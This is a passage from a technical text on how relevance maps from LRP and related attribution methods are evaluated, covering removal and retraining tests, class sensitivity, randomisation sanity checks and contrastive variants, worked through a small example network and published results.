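When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are removed together, LRP-0 predicts a drop of 9, but the logit drops by only 7, because the sum inside $h_1$ falls to −1 and the ReLU outputs zero instead. No other map can match every row either, because matching the single removals requires giving 6 points to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, which add up to 9. A test can therefore only measure how large the mismatch is.

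Researchers usually summarise the match as a correlation between relevance and leave-one-out scores, which hides some errors. The z-plus values 4.5, 3 and 1.5 lie on a straight line against 6, 3 and 0, so their correlation is 1, even though z-plus assigns relevance to an input that had no effect. Removing groups of inputs is a stricter test. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten common tests into one notation, and four of these tests correlate a group's summed relevance with the change in output when the whole group is removed. Over the seven removals in the table, that correlation is 0.98 for LRP-0 and 0.94 for z-plus.

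Each leave-one-out score takes a separate run of the network, so scoring every pixel in a 224 by 224 photograph takes 50,176 runs, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. The scores are also an imperfect standard. If a photograph shows two zebras and either would be enough for the label, removing one changes little, so both get scores near zero. A map that gives relevance to both zebras would correlate badly with these scores, even though it describes the network reasonably well.

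### Removing inputs in order of relevance

The removal test is cheaper and is the one behind most published comparisons. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, sort the regions of an image by relevance, remove the most relevant region, record the output, remove the next, and continue for $L$ steps. They then average the drops from the original output:

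$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test images. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. If the map ranks the regions well, the output drops sharply after the first few removals and the area is large.

For logit A, the LRP-0 map ranks $x_1$ as most relevant, followed by $x_2$ and $x_3$. Removing the inputs in that order lowers the logit from 9 to 3, 2 and then 0, an average drop of 5.5. Starting with $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ gives an average drop of 4.75. Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the least relevant input first. If the map is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Here the logit stays at 9 after the first removal, then falls to 6 and 0, an average drop of 3.

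All six rules compared above, from LRP-0 to the bounded rule, rank the inputs in the same order for A, so they all score 5.5, even though z-plus gives $x_3$ 1.5 points and alpha-beta gives it −3. In a photograph with thousands of regions, the rules do produce different orders, but the test still uses only the order, not the amounts of relevance. A good score therefore supports the ranking but is little evidence of whether a region contributed 6 points or 2.

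Samek and colleagues used the test to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis and with deconvolution, an older method that runs a convolutional network's operations in reverse. They took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections (ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397) and replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. Replacing 100 squares removed about 16 percent of the image. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Of the LRP rules, epsilon did slightly better than alpha-beta. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order.

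This was the first sizeable evidence for LRP, and it was reasonably careful. The team, which included inventors of LRP, used networks that other people had trained and did not tune the method's settings. But the team compared LRP with only two other methods, and one of those measures what would change the score, which is not what LRP measures. The areas also can't be compared across networks, because a larger area can reflect a better network as well as a better map. When Samek and colleagues followed a network through its training on small photographs, the area for its maps rose with its accuracy.

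### Deletion, insertion and the value filled in

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two variants that are now standard. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the target's probability, where a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. RISE itself makes maps by covering random parts of an image and recording the network's output each time.

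The two tests can disagree even when both are carried out correctly. In the small network, removing $x_3$ from the full input leaves A unchanged, but adding $x_3$ to a blank input raises A from 0 to 2. Adding each input alone gives 6, 4 and 2, and the z-plus map (4.5, 3, 1.5) is three quarters of these values. The two sets of values are similar because no other input can offset the effect of an input added alone, and z-plus counts only contributions that raise a unit's sum. The exact proportion is special to this example. The 1.5 points for $x_3$ are an error if the map is meant to show how much A would fall if $x_3$ were removed from the full input, but not if it is meant to show what $x_3$ can do alone.

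With real images, the shape of the map also affects the score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that finer, sharper maps score better on deletion, while coarser ones score better on insertion. It explains that a spread-out map adds more secondary information early on. It favors deletion because the first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

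How LRP ranks against other methods can depend heavily on whether the test is deletion or insertion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) tested LRP with the epsilon rule on ImageNet. LRP's deletion score of 0.014 tied for best with DeepLIFT, a related propagation method, and beat the 0.044 of RISE. On insertion, LRP scored only 0.28, while RISE came first with 0.50. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, LRP and RISE were nearly level on both tests.

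Guo and colleagues also report that different tests often give conflicting results, and they try to remove the conflict by proving that one ideal map would score best on all ten. Their proof assumes that a map with values from 0 to 1 can always give more relevance to whichever group of inputs changes the output more. This assumption fails for the small network. Removing $x_1$ lowers A by 6, but removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together lowers it by only 5. Because the map has no negative values, the pair can't have less relevance than $x_1$ alone. The ideal map may therefore not exist, so researchers still have to choose a test that fits their question.

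Testers also have to choose what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues list constant colours, blurring and cropping, and warn that each can introduce false evidence. For instance, if a test inserts an oval region onto a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore insert pixels onto a blurred image. For deletion they use constant values, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, which leaves the probability almost unchanged.

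The fill-in value can change the ranking of the inputs. In the small network, replacing $x_2$ with 0 lowers A by 3, which makes $x_2$ the second most important input for A. With a fill-in value of 1, replacing $x_1$ lowers A by 3, while replacing $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes nothing because both already equal 1. Replacing $x_2$ with 2 raises A by 3. None of these values is the one correct stand-in for a missing input. A removal score therefore depends on both the map and the fill-in value, so a fair comparison of two maps must at least use the same value for both.

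### Retraining after removal

Removing pixels also produces images unlike those the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much this affects accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to identify the object, so the original network must have failed largely because the altered images were unlike its training images.

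This is a serious problem for removal tests, because a map could score well by highlighting pixels whose removal disrupts the network, even if the network hadn't relied on them. It may partly explain LRP's excellent deletion score on ImageNet. Epsilon maps tend to highlight scattered single pixels, and blacking them out covers the photograph in specks. The score alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the specks.

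Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They make a map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels ranked most important with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat the training five times and record the average accuracy. If the removed pixels were the informative ones, even a network trained on the altered images should do badly.

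The first test of retraining after removing features used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. The features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Removing them in that order without retraining still lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features, 75 percent of the total, were gone and removal reached the useful ones.

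On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy maps, did clearly better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so the result is not evidence for or against it.

Besides its computing time, ROAR has the drawback that it tests a new network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises zebras only by their stripes, and a faithful map marks the stripes. After the stripes are removed, a new network can learn to use the grass, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map then scores poorly even though it is right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant features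 have been removed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that removing information about the network from a map can improve its ROAR score. In their hypothetical example, each image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. Each map marks whichever pixel the network treats as important. Editing every map to mark the first pixel improves the ROAR score, because the informative pixel is then always removed, but the edited maps no longer contain any information about the network.

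Blurring has a similar effect on real images. Song and colleagues smoothed maps from a range of methods, without using any information from the images or the networks, and the smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. Large connected holes destroy more of an object than scattered ones, regardless of which map produced them. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 percent when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

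Later variants have concentrated on how the removed pixels are filled in. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes problems that several groups found with ROAR's fixed fill-in value. With a single colour, the outline of the hole stays visible, and a zebra-shaped hole might itself reveal the label. Rong and colleagues changed how the pixels are replaced in their variant, ROAD (remove and debias). But the map still determines the shape of the holes, and smoothing the map improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues. A coarse map that beats a fine one on ROAR or ROAD should therefore be compared with a blurred version of the fine map before it is judged better.

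When the data are not photographs, removing part of the input may produce an impossible input, even if the removal is done sensibly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather variables constrain one another, so changing one alone often produces a state that the atmosphere could never be in. They suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together. They also question robustness tests, in which a map scores worse if a small change in the input alters it a lot, because a small change near a tipping point should have a large effect.

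### Choosing the output to track

Every test so far requires choosing an output to measure, and for contrastive maps that choice determines what counts as correct. Removing $x_1$ from the small network lowers A by 6 points, twice as much as removing $x_2$ does. But it also lowers B by 4, so the lead of A over B falls from 3 to 1, the same as when $x_2$ is removed. The two inputs therefore matter equally for the question "why A rather than B?". Removing $x_3$ doesn't change A but raises the lead to 4.

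| Removed | Logit A | A minus B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 0.95 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $x_3$ | 9 | 4 | 0.98 |

A good contrastive map for A against B would rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally and give $x_3$ a negative value. Scoring this map by the drop in logit A would count the tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a mistake and give no credit for being right about $x_3$. The same score favors an ordinary map for A, even though much of the drop that map correctly predicts may be common to every class. For example, removing half of the object can lower all the logits together and leave the predicted class unchanged.

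The logit difference is the natural output for comparing two named classes. The probability suits a comparison of the target with all the other classes, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. Wang and Wang used the probability in their albatross example, in which blurring evidence against a class unexpectedly lowered its probability. When the network is very confident, though, a large loss of evidence barely changes the probability. With two classes, a fall in the logit difference from 12 to 9 lowers it by only about 0.0001. The probability of A can also fall because a third class's logit rose, even if the difference between A and B is unchanged.

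Samek and colleagues noted in 2015 that their classifiers lacked the zero threshold for which LRP was designed, and they expected this to put LRP at a slight disadvantage. The missing threshold also means that the early image results tested how well LRP explains a class score rather than a choice between classes.

*GANMEX* (2020), which proposes generating comparison images of the contrast class, also adapts ROAR's retraining test to contrastive maps, which explain one class against another. It sorts the classes into pairs, such as zebra and elephant. It removes the pixels that favour zebra over elephant from each zebra photograph, and those that favour elephant over zebra from each elephant photograph. Then it trains a new classifier for that pair alone. The classifier can do badly only if the features that separate the two classes are gone, because the features they share don't help tell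 them apart. The adaptation keeps ROAR's weakness, which is that the new network may work quite differently from the original.

### Checking where the relevance falls

The pointing game is simpler than any removal test. As Petsiuk and colleagues describe it, a map scores a hit if its most relevant point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, and a miss otherwise. The final score is the proportion of hits, averaged over the classes. Because the network never runs on a changed image, the test avoids the problems with fill-in values.

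The pointing game measures location, not faithfulness, so a map that correctly showed the network relying on the grass around a zebra would count as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection, although they also use the game to compare their own method with others. The game can help test contrast in one situation, when a photograph contains objects of two classes and a person has marked both. A method that points to the same spot for zebra and elephant is then easy to catch. Even so, a hit on the right animal doesn't show that the network compared the two.

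A comparison with expert knowledge has the same weakness. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, trained a network to distinguish breast cancer samples from normal tissue by their gene activity, with about 90 percent accuracy. They checked whether four explanation methods concentrated on the neighbourhoods of four known cancer genes. With LRP, genes near ESR1 had 2.9 times the average relevance of other genes, while those near BRCA1 had 0.64 times. Integrated gradients gave ratios from 4.4 to 11.2. LRP may have missed something, or the network may have used other genes to recognise a tumour, and the comparison cannot show which.

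### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inventing a task in which they decide which features determine the label. If the network learns the task perfectly, they have good reason to expect relevance on those features. Higgins and colleagues did this with graph networks, which work on nodes joined by links and pass information between neighbouring nodes. They generated 300 small graphs for each of four tasks. The label depended on one node out of 8 in the "needle" task, a central node and its neighbours in the "hub" task, a connected group of 5 nodes out of 12 in the "pathway" task, and a chain of 5 nodes with unequal weights in the "cascade" task.

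LRP with the epsilon rule did about as well as integrated gradients and better than the other two methods. It put 92 percent of its relevance, measured by absolute value, on the right nodes in the hub task, 72 percent in the pathway task and 77 percent in the cascade task. Plain gradients put 77, 46 and 50 percent there. Spreading relevance evenly over the graph would give 42 percent in the pathway and cascade tasks, so LRP was clearly better than an even spread in those tasks and plain gradients were barely better.

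Higgins and colleagues also compared LRP rules with each other. The table shows the share of relevance on the right nodes.

| Rule | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gamma | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Alpha-beta | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Z-plus | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Outside the needle task, the most relevant node under epsilon and gamma was always one of the right ones, compared with 60 to 64 percent of the time under alpha-beta and z-plus. The evidence this gives against z-plus is weaker than it looks, because in half of the graphs the informative nodes had negative values, and the version of z-plus that Higgins and colleagues used sets negative inputs to zero before it divides the relevance. It therefore can't give those nodes any relevance, however much the network depends on them. The z-plus rule as defined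 earlier would count a negative input with a negative weight as a positive contribution, and might well have done better.

The needle results also need careful reading. Higgins and colleagues conclude that no LRP rule reliably finds a single decisive node. Yet the epsilon rule put 65 percent of its relevance on that node in their comparison of methods, against 16 percent in their comparison of rules. The network in the comparison of methods had learned the needle task perfectly, while the one in the comparison of rules was right only 80 percent of the time. If a network hasn't learned which node matters, its map should not mark that node, so the known answer is a fair test of a map only when the network has learned it.

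Higgs and colleagues trained a network on Lorenz-63, a set of three equations for a simplified, chaotic fluid flow. The network receives the current values of the three variables and predicts their values a short time later. Its predictions explain 99.99 percent of the variation in new data. The team used the equations, not the network, to calculate exactly how a small change in each variable affects the later state. They then multiplied these effects by the variables' values to get a reference for checking LRP and gradient times input.

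At 500 points along the flow, LRP maps from the epsilon and gamma rules correlated at 0.95 with gradient times input, while a version with z-plus in just one layer reached only 0.68. The z-plus version also did worse against the physical references. For every other method, the sizes of the contributions correlated at 0.86 or more with the reference built for that kind of method. When Higgs and colleagues checked attribution methods against a reference built for a different kind, the sizes correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33.

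The physical reference for LRP is calculated as gradient times input, so rules that approximate this formula were bound to do well and z-plus was bound to do worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the rules measure different things than that one of them is wrong. The difference still matters in forecasting, because users often want to know which influences push a value up and which hold it down, and z-plus discards the latter.

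Because the references describe the equations rather than the network, a mismatch can come from either the map or the network. Higgs and colleagues found the poorest agreement in the calm parts of the flow, where the forecasts were most accurate. They attribute this to the network, which can forecast well in those regions without having learned how the variables affect one another, because small errors hardly grow there. If they are right, some of the maps that agreed least with the physics may have accurately described what the network had learned.

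## Why maps for different classes often look alike

Removal tests check one map at a time. Comparing the maps for two classes on the same photograph can reveal another fault, that the maps barely differ. Class sensitivity is how much a relevance map changes when LRP explains a different class on the same input. If it is very low, the map can't help explain why the network chose one class over another.

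In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu and colleagues looked for this fault in three convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet). They used the bounded rule for the pixel layer and z-plus for the other convolutional and fully connected layers. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the hundred most probable so that the score to pass back was positive. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained both a zebra and an elephant, VGG16's zebra map and elephant map each marked both animals.

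Gu and colleagues compared the maps only by eye, so they could have missed small differences. But a map for ten random classes looked similar to the map for the top class, when the two should have looked very different.

They also traced relevance from eight units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, two layers below the classes, on a photograph that the network labelled a toyshop. The eight LRP maps were also nearly identical, although CLRP, their contrastive version of LRP, linked the units to different toys, such as a lion and a gorilla. Much of the difference between starting points must therefore disappear below the last two layers.

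### Masks and switches

Gu and colleagues first ruled out the approximation error in deep Taylor decomposition as a cause. They proved that, under the decomposition's assumptions, including the higher-order terms of the expansion yields the same propagation rules. They then attributed the similarity to ReLU masks, which record which units are active, and pooling switches, which record which unit had the largest value in each pooling window. The forward pass fixes both before LRP starts, and only the units they select can receive relevance. Gu and colleagues argued that the same units, and so the same pixels, receive relevance for every class, and that this pattern of pixels is what a viewer sees in the map.

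This explanation is incomplete because masks determine which inputs can receive relevance, but not how much each one gets. In the small network from the earlier sections, both hidden units are on for the input (2, 1, 1), so classes A and C have the same masks. Yet the z-plus map is (4.5, 3, 1.5) for A and (1.5, 0, 1.5) for C. Input $x_2$ receives a third of A's relevance and none of C's.

They don't fully determine which units receive relevance. Logit C has no connection from $h_1$, so $h_1$ gets no relevance when C is the target. In a real network under z-plus, last-layer units with negative weights to the target class get no relevance, and these units differ from class to class.

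The propagation rule also affects how alike the maps are. LRP-0 passes relevance through the same masks as z-plus, but the cosine similarity between its maps for A and C is 0.45, compared with 0.76 under z-plus. Cosine similarity is 1 for two maps that are positive multiples of each other and 0 for two maps at right angles. Any explanation of why the maps look alike must therefore involve the z-plus rule itself.

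### How the starting class fades

For a given photograph, the fractions in each layer are the same whichever class LRP starts from. The backward pass therefore produces every class's map by multiplying the starting relevance by the same matrices, one per layer. Under z-plus, none of the fractions is negative, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that a long product of such non-negative matrices tends toward rank one. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single column, so every class would get the same map except for its scale, which heatmap software usually removes.

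The small network can show the process if it gets more layers. Under z-plus, $h_1$ divides its relevance among the inputs in the shares (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $h_2$ in the shares (0.5, 0, 0.5). Suppose that extra layers of two units sit above the hidden layer. In each of them, the first unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the first unit below and 40 percent to the second, while the second unit does the reverse. If the two units in one layer hold shares $a$ and $b$, the difference one layer down is

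$$(0.6a + 0.4b) - (0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.2\,(a - b)$$

Each added layer shrinks the difference fivefold. If all the relevance starts on one of the two top units, the share that reaches $x_2$ after $k$ added layers is

$$0.25 \pm 0.25 \times 0.2^k$$

with the plus sign for the first unit and the minus sign for the second.

| Added layers | Share of $x_2$, starting from the first unit | Share of $x_2$, starting from the second unit |
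|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.252 | 0.248 |

The two maps disagree completely about $x_2$ with no added layers, but they look identical in a heatmap after three layers are added, even though all the masks are open and block no relevance. Each layer takes a weighted average, and repeated averaging evens out the differences.

How quickly the difference between the maps shrinks depends on how thoroughly the layers mix relevance. If each unit passed all its relevance to a single unit that received none from elsewhere, the difference would never shrink. The theorem in *When Explanations Lie* therefore excludes cases where two columns of the limiting product are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, this means relevance from two starting points ends up on separate pixels.

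Real layers can mix much faster than those in the example. The first fully connected layer of VGG16 takes 25,088 inputs, from 512 channels at each of 49 positions in the image. A z-plus map for one of its units sums the positive contributions of all the channels at each position. These sums probably depend more on the overall activity at each position than on the unit's weights, which would explain why the eight toyshop maps looked the same.

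LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it keeps negative fractions. The fractions of an LRP-0 unit also add up to 1, but they can be 1.5 and −0.5. If one unit sends 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second, and another unit does the reverse, the layer doubles the difference between two starting points. DeepLIFT also avoids the convergence. In ReLU networks without biases, its Rescale rule with a baseline of zero gives the same map as gradient times input, and therefore as LRP-0. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ above zero also has some negative fractions, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and researchers have to measure whether its maps converge.

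Sixt and colleagues started from different relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between them as they passed them down the network. They studied LRP and seven other methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop and guided backpropagation. They report that every method except DeepLIFT produced explanations that ignored the later layers. For LRP, this finding applies to the rules that separate positive and negative contributions, not to LRP-0.

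### Randomising the weights

If maps hardly depend on the starting class, they shouldn't depend much on the weights of the last layers either. A common test of explanation methods replaces the last layer's weights with random ones, which is much like asking for the map of a new, meaningless class.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed comparing a trained network's map with the map of the same network after its weights are randomised. A method meant to explain what a network learned should give a clearly different map after this change. In the cascading version of the test, they randomise the top layer first and work downwards until no trained weights are left. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others.

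"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random values. It used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

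The result for gradient times input depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values. After they had randomised several blocks, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed high because the large values were in similar places. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers, so the direction of the evidence was lost.

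The same holds for LRP-0 wherever it equals gradient times input. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies every gradient by the pixel value. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an input by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the input still dominated, especially in pictures with a black background. This multiplication can therefore make LRP-0 maps for two classes look alike, independently of averaging. A heatmap of absolute values hides the signs, which are the part that differs, so signed maps are better for comparing classes.

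Adebayo and colleagues did not test z-plus. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) later applied cascading randomisation to LRP on VGG-16, and the structure of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. This result is consistent with the rank-one argument, though it comes from a single image.

### When similar maps are justified

A map that survives randomisation isn't necessarily wrong. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test and removal tests rank methods very differently. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the weights were randomised from the top layer down, but they clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a removal test that replaced patches with blurred ones. The team included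 several of LRP's developers, who had an interest in the outcome, but their objections can be checked on their merits.

They first object to the way researchers measure similarity. Many use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches of two maps $A$ and $B$. It multiplies two fractions. The first compares the average values of the patches, and the second compares their patterns:

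$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. A low value counts as success in this test because it means the map changed. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so the second fraction is nearly zero too. A method that outputs random noise and ignores the network therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain part of their success in this test.

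Binder and colleagues also argue that some likeness is correct. They split the network into lower layers $\phi$, which keep their trained weights, and upper layers $g$, which become random:

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel almost no relevance both before and after $g$ is randomised. When VGG-16 was randomised above layer 12 with five random seeds, lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed irrelevant in the maps, while the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course kept their relevance, positive or negative.

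Skip connections are another reason. They add a layer's input to its output, so the input still gets through when the layer is randomised. In the classifier ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the 1,000 logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. If the outputs have hardly changed, the explanation shouldn't change much.

The argument about $\phi$ also applies to two classes on an untouched network. Both logits are computed from the same lower layers, so their maps should match on pixels that don't affect those layers' output. This limits how different two faithful maps can be, but it doesn't justify nearly identical maps. In the small network, removing $x_2$ lowers logit A by 3 and raises logit C by 1, so maps that gave $x_2$ the same share for A and C would be wrong for at least one of them. Whether similar maps are a fault therefore depends on how the two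 logits change when parts of the photograph are removed, which can't be measured with SSIM or by looking at the maps.

### A rival explanation

Binder and colleagues also argue that channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even after the layers above them are randomized, so the map should keep highlighting the same places. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) dispute both this argument and the rank-one argument in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

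Guided backpropagation is just as insensitive as z-plus, although it keeps negative weights and so doesn't multiply non-negative matrices. Both methods discard part of the negative backward signal. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a wide network with one hidden layer and suitably random weights, rules that do this produce a map that is approximately the input itself. Each active unit's weight vector points roughly toward the input, and when many such vectors are added, their components in other directions cancel. Zheng and colleagues argue that something similar happens at every layer of a deep network, so the map shows which information from the image survives rather than a score for each pixel.

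The theorem holds only if the weights point equally in all directions, which is no longer true after training. In measurements on VGG-16, maps from the trained network resembled the input less than maps from a random network did. In a picture of a bird, they kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches around it. Such maps help show what the network picks up, but they would be much the same for any class.

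To test the large-activation account, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest 10 percent of activations in a layer, then from only the smallest 10 percent of the nonzero ones. The two starting points gave different maps when the layer was near the input, but the difference disappeared in higher layers, so large activations can't be why the maps look alike. For z-plus, though, the rank-one argument already implies this result, because two separate sets of units lead to the same map if there are enough layers below them.

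One experiment against the rank-one argument damages the upper layers in two ways. Randomising the weights left the maps mostly intact. Setting most of the weights to zero, for instance by keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a linear layer, removed much of the maps' content. If the lower layers had reached rank one, neither change should have affected the maps.

This shows that some changes to the top layers can alter the map, which is consistent with the averaging argument. Averaging shrinks a difference at every layer, so the size of the initial difference still matters. Random weights spread relevance over many units, and these wide distributions tend to be similar. Keeping only a handful of connections concentrates relevance on a few units, which is a far less typical distribution, and the difference may need more layers to fade. For z-plus, averaging remains the simplest explanation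 of why the class has so little effect, while guided backpropagation needs an explanation like the one Zheng and colleagues offer.

### Mixing rules by depth

If z-plus averages away the differences between classes and LRP-0 does not, one remedy is to use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the upper layers and z-plus or a similar rule below. Practitioners were already doing this because the maps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the practice in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) and reported that choosing rules by depth made the maps more specific to the class and better at locating the object.

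The two-unit example shows how this can help and where the help ends. Suppose that a class has positive evidence from one unit at the top and negative evidence from the other, so that LRP-0 assigns them shares of 3 and −2. These still add up to 1, but they differ by 5, whereas z-plus shares can differ by at most 1. If z-plus then handles the $k$ layers below, the share of $x_2$ is

$$0.25 + 1.25 \times 0.2^k$$

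One mixing layer reduces the share to 0.5, where z-plus alone would have started, so the signed rule at the top delays the shrinkage by exactly one layer. The delay is longer for classes whose evidence almost cancels, because their shares are larger, but each layer below still shrinks the difference by the same factor.

In convolutional networks the gain could be larger than this suggests. A convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so these layers mix the channels at one place in the image much faster than they mix distant places. The fully connected layers combine all positions at once. Applying LRP-0 there can assign positive relevance to the zebra's side of the photograph and negative relevance to the elephant's side. Z-plus in the convolutional layers would then fill in each animal's shape without mixing the two sides much. This would explain an improvement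 in both class sensitivity and localisation. Combining the rules would help less with two classes that could both describe the same object, such as two species of seabird, because they differ in details that the lower layers average over.

The randomisation experiment by Binder and colleagues on VGG-16 also used a mixture of rules, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional ones. The gamma constant fell from 1 near the input to 0.01 near the top, so negative weights kept nearly their full influence in the upper layers. The maps kept many of the same structures after randomisation. Choosing rules by depth therefore makes a heatmap depend more on the class, but it can still outline the same objects.

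### Measuring the overlap between two classes

Most of the evidence so far comes from pictures or from randomised networks. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, proposed a direct test of class sensitivity on trained networks. For each image, they make one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable. They take the top 5 percent of pixels in each map and measure what proportion of these pixels the two maps share. A method passes if its median overlap is below 50 percent by a statistically significant margin.

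The paper that introduced CASE, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, compared it with Grad-CAM and four related methods, all of which weight the activation maps of one chosen layer and add them up. The tests used ConvNeXt-Large, DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For each network and dataset, 1,000 validation images were sampled, and only those that the network classified correctly were kept. The paper mentions CLRP but tests neither it nor ordinary LRP, so the results provide no direct evidence about relevance propagation.

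The table shows which methods passed the test on ImageNet. The last column gives the results of repeating the test on DenseNet with activations from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolutional layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
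| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ScoreCAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every method passed on DenseNet at first, and the five older methods passed again when it was retrained on another dataset with five random seeds. Four of them failed when moved to the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues suggest this is because fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class in DenseNet's last convolutional layer, while nearly all are active in the normalisation layer. Classes that use different channels can have different maps, but if the same channels respond to the object whatever the class, most ways of weighting them will highlight the same place.

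Grad-CAM stops at a single layer, so repeated averaging on the way down to the pixels can't be the reason it fails. Maps can look alike because the classes share evidence. This problem is more general than the one with z-plus, and replacing the propagation rule won't solve it.

CASE removes the shared part from the gradient. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients with respect to the activations. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for the target and $\bar\gamma$ is this average, CASE uses

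$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The method subtracts the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average. It then weights the activations by what remains and keeps the positive values.

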